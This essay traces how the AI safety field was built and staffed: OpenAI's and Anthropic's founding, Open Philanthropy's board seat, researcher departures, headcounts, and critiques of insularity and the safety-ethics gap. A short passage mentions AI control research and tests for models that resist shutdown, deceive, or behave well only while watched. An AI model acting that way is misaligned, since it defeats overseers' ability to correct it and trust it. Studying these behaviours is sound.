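Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was worried about AI well before most people in the industry. In 2011, a year after the company started, he called it his number one risk for the century. Two of DeepMind's early safety researchers came from non-profits that had promoted the same worry. Victoria Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Jan Leike had worked at Bostrom's institute. Both helped write "AI Safety Gridworlds". Leike also worked with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, on the 2017 paper in which people trained a program by choosing between video clips.

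Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy (2017) summarised OpenAI's mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

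At first OpenAI's founders strongly emphasized distributing AI itself broadly, so that no single company or government could use it to dominate the rest. This might help against a tyrant, but it does much less to protect against a machine with the wrong goal, because careless people would get the machine too. Open Philanthropy thought broad distribution might turn out to be good or bad, since institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse and accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

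La Nación attributes the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic to researchers linked to the AI safety movement, which describes Anthropic better than OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's founding researchers were known for ordinary deep learning research, and in 2017 most of its work aimed to make AI more capable.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director took charge of its safety and governance work.

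Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI would do with the money. It wanted to be close to a company that was openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the research and employing top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might well have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on safety. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

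Open Philanthropy also hoped the partnership would help recruit people by making safety research more respectable and improving the careers open to leading thinkers who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

The people involved in the grant had unusually close ties. Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. It also said it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. It had consulted other organisations too, including some focused on safety, but a reader could reasonably wonder how independent the advice was.

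A month later the blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, asked what OpenAI was getting out of the arrangement. Its founding donors had pledged up to a billion dollars, so another $30 million was useful but hardly decisive. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI was getting an endorsement from a respected funder of AI safety, whose grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy might have partly agreed, because it wanted safety work to gain legitimacy from OpenAI. But the grant could also give OpenAI legitimacy, and a worried graduate who saw it had one more reason to think that OpenAI was a good place to work.

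Karnofsky seems to have regularly raised safety and governance while on OpenAI's board and urged the company's leaders to spend time on them. His effect is hard to establish because nobody can easily show what they would have done without him. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a competing company. He joined that company in 2025.

In November 2023, four OpenAI directors, including Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had not given safety as their reason, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. It does suggest that a board seat gave less power than it seemed to in 2017, because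 the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

### The people who left in 2020 and 2021

By 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei had come to think Altman was putting speed ahead of safety. They left OpenAI with about 15 colleagues, including Olah, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its founders promised to be more careful than their competitors and received early investment from the AI safety movement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Asilomar conference, led the first investment round.

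Anthropic was therefore founded by people who thought the previous safety-minded company had become too reckless. They wanted to build some of the most capable models so that they could study the dangers directly and show competitors how to handle them. Some early investors seem to have believed that Anthropic would stay behind the leading companies. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that there is at least some evidence for this, and that breaking such a promise would count against the company. He adds that Anthropic made sacrifices early on to avoid advancing the state of the art, so its reluctance was probably real even if it didn't last.

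Christiano, who had joined OpenAI in 2017 and helped to invent RLHF there, had similar worries but left in 2021 to found a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. The centre now works on theoretical methods in case today's methods fail completely. Its testing team later became METR. Redwood Research, another non-profit in Berkeley, also began in 2021. Its co-founder Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI, so it was not an offshoot of OpenAI, but some former OpenAI staff joined it, including Ziegler, who later moved to Anthropic.

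Christiano then ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The role gives him a seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on a committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, his former employer. His main job is still at the Alignment Research Center, as Wiblin explains in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

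Four of the six "Concrete Problems" authors already worked at companies when the paper came out in 2016, so the group's careers don't fit a simple story of idealists leaving universities for industry. Amodei had worked at Baidu under Andrew Ng, who thought worries about AI extinction risk were premature. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, stayed there for eight more years. Of the two who were at universities, Christiano went to OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley.

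### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years, which was more than an outside researcher could get.

The promise was generous by the standards of 2023, but it covered only the computing power that OpenAI already had. The computing used to train leading models has grown by roughly 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, it would have about 311 times as much after four years. The team could then have received the full 20 per cent it was promised and still have had only about 0.06 per cent of the company's total.

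Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Schulman followed in August. Both had objections to OpenAI or ambitions it did not satisfy, and both thought another AI company was the best place to act on them.

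Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at AI Impacts before joining OpenAI, left OpenAI in the same spring. Instead of joining another company, he founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligent systems eventually exterminate people. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article, counts him among several researchers who left because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough.

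Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. Mrinank Sharma resigned from its safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", according to Fortune. Others had joined Anthropic because it seemed safer, so his resignation suggests that the disagreement was partly about whether to build such systems at all.

### Moving within a company, or out of philosophy

Some people became safety researchers without changing employer. Alex Irpan had worked on robots at Google for eight years when he moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2024. He took an interest in effective altruism between about 2015 and 2018, but he didn't have a LessWrong account and said that joining a safety team didn't mean he endorsed the community around it.

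Fear was only one of several reasons Irpan gave for moving. He had been on the robotics team longer than his manager and wanted a change. He cared more about how agents make decisions than about hardware, and thought software agents would be useful in the real world before robots were. He had thought earlier safety research was too theoretical to matter, but by 2024 there was plenty of experimental work that suited his skills.

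Irpan had also worked through questions about the danger, such as whether advanced AI would develop goals, whether it would seek power and whether it would succeed. His answers gave a combined chance of disaster of about 2 per cent, which he thought was high enough to be worth working on. He had once hoped that companies would learn to make AI safe by selling it for low-stakes uses. After ChatGPT, he thought customers and companies were so eager for the best models that they would not take enough care.

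Other recruits from the same circles went to work on making models more capable. Jacob Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent his young adulthood among the rationalists in London. He tried commodity trading and then moved to Silicon Valley, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, another *Wall Street Journal* reprint. He worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. He resigned in September 2026 over the danger of AI.

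Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and joined Open Philanthropy in 2019. He came to lead a team that examined the beliefs about AI risk behind its spending, which colleagues summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". After nearly seven years, he left in November 2025 for Anthropic, an AI developer, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

### How many took this route

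MATS reported in 2025 that more than 200 of its former fellows were working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations. Only the first three are companies that build the most capable models, and the total doesn't show how many of the fellows work at them. MATS also recruits mentors from those companies, so a fellow can spend three months working for someone who may later want to hire them.

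*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS and several that focus on policy. Its author reviewed the profiles of more than 600 current and former participants by hand. More than 200 came from MATS and only 11 from the smallest programme, so MATS has a large effect on any average. About one person in five had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up each programme's success stories would count some people twice. The profiles could also show which programmes send the most people to Anthropic or DeepMind, and how many stay in the field after a few years, but the analysis does not answer these questions.

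*C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that asked former fellows where they worked and what MATS had done for them. The survey received 123 replies, from roughly a quarter of the people who had been through the programme. Answering was voluntary, and successful and engaged fellows were more likely to reply, so the survey's percentages are not reliable estimates for everyone MATS had trained.

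In an earlier survey, three people who had finished MATS before the winter of 2023–24 said they worked on making AI more capable. Two of them worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic, and the third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety. Three is very few, though people may be reluctant to give that answer on a survey from the programme that trained them in safety. The line between capabilities and safety work is also unclear, since one of the three described the job as both alignment and pretraining.

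### Whether worried people should work there

Carlsmith's main argument for joining is that AI companies can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can study the newest models and publish what they find, set an example for testing, and tell governments when a system is dangerous. They could eventually put large numbers of AI systems to work on safety research. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do these things, and that the benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race.

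He tested this by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, and felt worse about that version. But he recognised that he also had to imagine what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead. If several hundred capable safety researchers were spread across universities, governments and non-profits, the comparison might come out differently. He was also wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be very expensive. This is a serious limit, because the decisions that matter most for extinction, such as whether to delay a powerful model, are likely to be expensive.

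A more specific objection to Carlsmith's own project is that a document describing good behaviour does nothing to control an AI that ignores it, and most of the danger may come from AIs that ignore it. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but replies that an AI could also cause a disaster while following its instructions, as the algorithms did in Wiblin's story about the cancer pill. Many cases will fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and good instructions might also stop a powerful person from misusing the AI.

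Someone can think a company does more harm than good and still believe that a particular employee makes it better. By default, a new employee helps the company do more of what it already does. A safety researcher could be an exception, and Carlsmith names Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose work at Anthropic seems to him good and right. The argument is easier to accept when the employee tests models for deception than when the employee makes them more powerful.

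The usual defence of working at an AI company is that less careful people would otherwise build the technology. Ian Prasad Philbrick of *Slate* called this reasoning a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. Each company can say the same of the others, so no amount of evidence about the danger leads any of them to stop. Carlsmith agrees with much of this, and believes that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he doubts that closing Anthropic now would bring this about, since some of its competitors would carry on regardless.

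People who want governments to slow AI down often think this work is best done from outside AI companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith wants a slowdown too, but he thinks someone must use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. Companies could also make a slowdown easier by providing credible evidence of danger. He has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he accepts that he is adding to this problem. If those people come to think alike, or if Anthropic makes a bad mistake, much of the field could go wrong at once.

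Working at a company can also make people less willing to speak. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get approval before publishing about his work there. He could otherwise write what he liked as long as he spoke only for himself, but he still expected informal pressure. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, claims that current employees are discouraged from discussing extinction risk, mostly by company culture and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. His evidence is that a set of interviews on the subject came mainly from former staff. But former staff may have left because they were more worried, and Hubinger publicly gave his own estimate of the risk while leading a team at Anthropic.

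Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise in writing not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after they were reported by Kelsey Piper, who had written *Vox*'s 2018 introduction to AI risk. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, which Carlsmith calls bad, but it has stopped enforcing them.

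Shares create a less obvious conflict of interest. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked why someone who might have to judge whether Claude was safe would accept shares that could lose value if they judged it unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that their own shares had very little effect on their decisions. They had pledged half to charity, and since many colleagues planned to give to similar causes, they would want the company to succeed almost as much if they owned no shares. Another reader replied that people can't always tell what influences them. The planned donations could create another problem, because if Anthropic's staff become some of the largest donors to AI safety, organisations that ought to criticise the company may come to depend on its share price.

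In September 2026 Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all the value of his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes him alongside Geoffrey Irving, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Thomas may well mean it, but employees seldom face such a clear trade. They usually have to decide whether to object to one release or one weakened safeguard, when the effect on the company is easier to see than the uncertain effect on survival.

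A well-known safety researcher who joins a company also makes the company look more trustworthy. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements before he started at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and wrote that Anthropic could play an important part in causing it. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us. Most new employees publish nothing like this, so outsiders see only that another worried person has chosen to work there. Carlsmith said he would leave if he decided the job was a mistake, but thought he was more likely to leave for more useful work.

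## How did this way of recruiting shape who is in the field and what it studies?

*Building the field of AI safety* reports that the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The article attributes much of this growth to recruitment and training, and it encourages people to take jobs in both. Few research fields have grown by first convincing people of an alarming conclusion and then teaching them how to study it. A field that grows this way could fill up with people who think alike, or who study only the dangers they read about first.

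### About eleven hundred people

According to a detailed count from September 2025, AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The same person had counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical for 2022.

The newer count covers 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Its compiler searched for them online, then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people there worked on safety. The guesses for AI companies look low. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40.

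The list probably misses more people at universities. A member of Russell's centre at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list, and pointed out that many academics study safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. The list also leaves out many Chinese institutes. In other places it counts too many people. It includes 25 at a Cambridge centre for the study of intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

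Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people who had written about AI safety, and not about AI ethics, at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, about 16 times the number of technical posts on the list. All but 1,233 of them had written only one paper, so most were probably students or colleagues who worked on the subject briefly. The size of the field therefore depends on whether it includes everyone who has worked on the subject or only the people who have made it their job.

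The rate of growth is also uncertain. A curve fitted to the count gives 21 per cent a year for technical staff, but that figure rests on the assumption that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, although Farquhar found the equivalent of three or four there at the end of 2016. Inflating the early years makes growth look too slow. Growing from a few dozen people to over a thousand in eight years would take more than 50 per cent a year. But some of the rise since 2022 comes from a longer search that found organisations the first count had missed.

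### From idealised agents to language models

The list also shows roughly what people work on. Adding up the staff of the technical organisations still active in 2025 gives these totals for four of its categories.

| Type of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 122 |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do and how they behave | 100 |
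| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations: the mathematics of idealised agents | 8 |

Most of the others are at organisations that do several kinds of work. The list gives each organisation only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, which can't be right. But no plausible correction would raise the count for agent foundations much. MIRI, once the field's largest technical group, worked on agent foundations. The list marks its technical research as closed since 2024 and counts its remaining staff under advocacy.

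People who joined the field after reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky had read about machines that pursue a fixed goal with perfect consistency. Most of them now study chatbots and the agents that companies build from chatbots. Language models arrived between 2015 and 2025, and a researcher could run an experiment on one in an afternoon. The arguments about AI risk stayed much the same over that period, so they can't explain the change in what these researchers study.

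Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Bostrom's institute, thinks the older picture still has too much influence. When asked what mistakes people had made in building the field, he said they had assumed, without examining the idea, that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system must resemble an animal. Animals descend from creatures that had to survive to reproduce, each with a single body and point of view, while AI systems have no such history. He thinks the field has treated possibilities as inevitable and so takes a dangerously narrow view of the problem.

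This criticism is more serious than a complaint about manners because it concerns Omohundro's chess robot and the work that built on it. If capable AI could consist of many separate services with no lasting goals, some of the field would be preparing for a machine that nobody has to build. But companies do seem to want to build it. They train models to pursue a task for hours and get past obstacles because customers will pay for that. The assumption that capable AI will have lasting goals therefore fits real systems better than it did in 2017, but because of commercial choices, and different choices might still avoid some of the danger.

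### One community, four practices

The best-known outside study of the field's culture is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, which the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and scholars of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the centre where they did the work, they looked at four practices:

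- career advice and online forums;
- AI forecasting;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student goes back to the forums that supplied the original argument and reads papers there about making such models safer. A newcomer can learn what to worry about, find a job, and have their research read and judged, all within a fairly small group of people.

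*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography. It highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, the policy influence of a fairly small group, and the risk of an intellectual monoculture. Ethnography is good at showing how practices fit together, but it can't measure how similar the members' opinions are or how many of them would have thought the same anyway.

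The study appeared in a special issue on ideologies of AI and the concentration of power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. This setting matters a little because the editors set out to be critical, while the field's own recruiters are friendly to it.

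Prizes offer evidence both for and against the charge that the field is a monoculture. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). The fund first stated its own beliefs, including a 15 per cent chance that loss of control over AI would lead to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, if people built general AI by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis lowered that figure to 7 per cent or raised it to 35 per cent would win $500,000.

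The fund made an unusual offer of half a million dollars to people who proved it wrong, but contestants had to publish their entries, or at least link to them, on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or a related site for alignment research. The fund's staff would judge whether an entry had changed their minds, although a panel of outside forecasters could also award prizes. A sceptical professor who had never used those forums might not have heard of the contest, or might have doubted that an outsider could win. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt within months, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

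Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest the next year and received 135 entries. It separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters tried to persuade each other about the risks to humanity, and recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at well under 1 per cent, far below what most people in the field believed. So the field's main funder paid for evidence against its own position, though this didn't noticeably slow its spending on AI risk.

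### Forums instead of referees

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who feared existential risk built their own intellectual world, and so escaped some of academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths. People who mention these strengths usually mean peer review, in which other specialists criticise a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

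Some critics share the fear. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* is by a technical safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. The researcher complains of "rot" in effective altruism and attributes it to wrong answers to practical questions, such as whether the movement's forum is a good tool for finding the truth and how much peer review helps. The researcher also asks whether members should defer to other members' consensus on such questions.

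*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises a related concern about newcomers who find the arguments confusing but accept the conclusion anyway. It quotes Rohin Shah, who started the Alignment Newsletter: "incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs which lead to useless solutions". Bad arguments also put off machine learning researchers, who notice the flaws. The post concedes that some people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why it matters, which seems right. An engineer can build a good test for deception on someone else's instructions, though whoever decides which tests to build needs to understand the argument.

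In *aog's Shortform* on LessWrong, aog called people's views on general AI "suspiciously correlated", as though they had spread through friendships and popular writing more than through independent thought. aog adds that this isn't unique to AI, and that new ideas often need a small group of people to develop them together. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because people who see the same evidence should often agree. In its surveys, AI Impacts questioned conference authors, most of whom probably had little to do with effective altruism, and their median answer in 2023 for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was still 5 per cent.

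Forums were useful when MIRI and Bostrom's institute started, because few referees would have taken a paper on superintelligence seriously. On a forum, people could publish their work, get criticism within hours and correct it. That justification has weakened as the subject has become respectable. Roytburg and Miller found 510 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at the conferences they studied in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. A researcher with a sound experiment on language models can now submit it for peer review like anyone else.

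*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and document their attempts to break their own results. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it. This would help with experiments, but less with arguments about machines that don't exist yet, where a shared assumption could do the most harm.

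### How far apart safety and ethics are

AI ethics is another field that studies harm from AI. Its researchers work on problems such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the treatment of people who have little say in how companies use AI. Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often they work with AI safety researchers.

They started with 102,329 papers from the twelve conferences. They kept those whose text matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The model was needed because, in a trial with unrelated papers, the safety list wrongly accepted 41 per cent and the ethics list 56 per cent. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based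 on all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a line joins two people who have written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors. Their main measure is homophily, the share of lines that join people on the same side. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

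The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. The three percentages imply the following split.

| Who wrote together | Out of 100 collaborations | If people ignored the divide |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 47 | 31 |
| Two ethics researchers | 36 | 20 |
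| One of each | 17 | 49 |

The last column shows the numbers expected if everyone had as many collaborations as they actually do but chose partners without regard to field. Collaborations across the divide are about a third as common as they would be in that case, so the separation is real.

It is less clear how much this means. The percentages are consistent only if every collaboration falls into one of those three rows, so the calculation must either leave out mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, slightly more than half, were mixed. Someone who wrote one paper on jailbreaks and another on hate speech would count as mixed. People who publish regularly in this area are more likely to have used both vocabularies than only one.

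Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate one author from another, counting a co-author as one step away and a co-author's co-author as two. Within five steps, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers could reach each other, compared with 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each field. The cross-field figure rose to 21.5 per cent in networks where they had shuffled the field labels, so they concluded that something keeps the two fields apart. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher, probably because ethics research consists of many small groups.

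Roytburg and Miller's weakest claim is that a few people hold AI safety and AI ethics together. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is typical of co-author networks. The share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, which they call fragility. But 1 per cent of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so this removed everyone in the group whose share was being measured.

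The study also doesn't compare these two subjects with another pair. People usually write papers with others who study the same thing, so researchers in computer vision and in translation might be just as far apart. The study leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where many of the people most worried about extinction publish. Its safety terms include "robustness" and "red teaming", which many researchers with no opinion on superintelligence work on. The study therefore describes a gap between two academic subjects but provides little evidence about whether recruiting people through fear of extinction caused it.

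### Present harms

Many critics think this way of recruiting caused the gap, or at least made it worse. Roytburg and Miller call one common complaint the "distraction argument", and cite the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among its sources. Critics who make this argument say that talent, money and attention are limited, so focusing on an unlikely future catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI is harming now, many of them already badly treated. Justice for those people then has to wait until the speculative risk has been dealt with. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the engineers' side, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

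The distraction argument is more convincing for attention than for money or research output. Much of the early money for AI safety came from donors who had been comparing it with malaria nets and pandemic prevention, and it is hard to believe they would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software. A minister or a newspaper can deal with only a few AI problems at once, so safety and ethics may compete for their attention. There is little sign that safety research has crowded out ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. However, 1,349 of all the papers came from two ethics conferences, so safety papers probably outnumber ethics papers at general machine learning conferences.

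*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects to the division itself. It reviews mainly peer-reviewed work on AI safety and finds that a great deal of it addresses practical faults in existing systems, such as models that fail when someone slightly alters their input. Much of this research continues older work on making machines safe, and people can do it without believing in an existential threat. Tying the field's name to existential risk could exclude researchers who don't hold that belief, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the risk against sensible safety measures.

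Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reach a similar view through philosophy. On the simplest definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias or privacy belongs as much as work on deception. They note that this conflicts with how many people in the field use the term, which is only for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and they think the field should change its usage.

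A wider definition of safety would make the field look more varied, but it would not change who gets the jobs, because a funder that wants to prevent extinction will still pay for work it thinks prevents extinction. The review still helps separate the effects of recruitment from other influences by showing what researchers study when nobody has recruited them with an argument about extinction.

### Who was missing

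People inside the field also criticize it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews that the research non-profit FAR AI held with AI safety researchers and others in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, some respondents thought it had relied too heavily on theoretical argument, kept too much to itself and put people off with extreme views. Others regretted its support for the leading AI companies, or said it had ignored policy for too long.

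The interviewer asked people for their own opinions, not ones they had deferred to others on, which was sensible in a field that worries about herd thinking. The wording of the questions changed as the interviews went on, so the answers shouldn't be tallied as if everyone had been asked the same thing. Still, the insiders interviewed made the same complaints as outsiders, that the field is insular and neglects policy, though they had less reason to make them.

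The neglect of policy seems to have partly ended, since non-technical staff grew from about a quarter of the field in 2022 to nearly half in 2025. The figures are less reassuring on a related complaint, that training programmes produce too many researchers and too few managers, organisers and communicators. Organisations that the list classes as advocacy had about 80 people in 2025, or 7 per cent of the total.

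Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* links this imbalance to violence. The article followed an attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated. It argues that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, so frightened and angry people had no political movement to join. One attack can't establish that link, and a larger movement might have included more violent people as well as more peaceful ones. But the books, forums and career guides of 2014 to 2017 were aimed at people who might do research, donate or advise governments, and offered very little to anyone else.

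Narrow membership can cause mistakes as well as bad publicity. After FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the Future Fund itself. Some effective altruists took this as evidence that their movement was too uniform and too deferential to notice risks close to home. Others called the remark a play on words, because judging whether a donor is honest takes different skills from estimating the chance of human extinction. That objection was fair, but the movement had come to depend on one man's money, and few of the people who relied on it had asked where it came from.

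### Arguments, money and employers

Researchers would still have studied some of the field's subjects if fear of extinction had never drawn anyone into it. *AI Safety for Everyone* finds interpretability and resistance to tampering among the concerns of people with ordinary motives, and any company that sells a chatbot has reason to care whether strangers can make it misbehave. It is much harder to imagine "AI control" without Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Researchers in this area, which Redwood Research developed, look for safeguards that would hold even if a model were deliberately working against its owners. Only about 11 people on the 2025 list belong to organisations devoted to it. Tests of whether a model would resist shutdown or behave well only while watched are similarly hard to imagine without the two writers, because people had to take their argument seriously before they would think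 of looking for such behaviour.

Money and public alarm explain more about the field's size. About two in five of the posts on the list are at organisations founded in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a concern for ministers as well as researchers. Roughly 135 posts are at the British, American and European government bodies, none of which existed before then. Funders can also affect what people find convincing. One of Transformer's readers pointed out that someone whose whole plan depends on one law passing, or one company changing its practice, may struggle to judge whether their research is useful. The same reader thought that common measures of success suit funders who want a certain number of people to move into AI safety full-time.

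Employers mostly decide which systems researchers can study. Less than ten years ago, according to Transformer, a university group could train a language model on a handful of chips. After OpenAI's breakthrough in 2018, training soon cost more than universities could afford. Someone who cared about superintelligence in 2017 and wanted to run experiments ended up studying whatever systems the companies built.

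These causes are hard to separate completely because people recruited early often went on to lead efforts that began for other reasons. Governments set up safety institutes for their own reasons, then hired people such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI years before. Officials who didn't know of LessWrong could therefore end up funding tests that its readers had thought of first.

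## Did recruiting worried people speed up the AI they were worried about?

Some critics, many of them inside the field, think AI safety has done something worse than become insular. They say it has helped to bring dangerous AI closer. On this view, warnings about superintelligence told founders, investors and gifted graduates that AI would be the most powerful technology ever made, and some of them decided to make it. Safety researchers then found ways to get AI systems to do what people asked, which made the systems easier to sell and brought in money for larger ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), wrote that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, "speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities". ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

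To show that recruiting worried people backfired, it would take evidence that their work made powerful AI arrive sooner than it would have without them, and that losing that time did more harm than their work did good, not just that some of the inventors were worried.

### Judging clips two at a time

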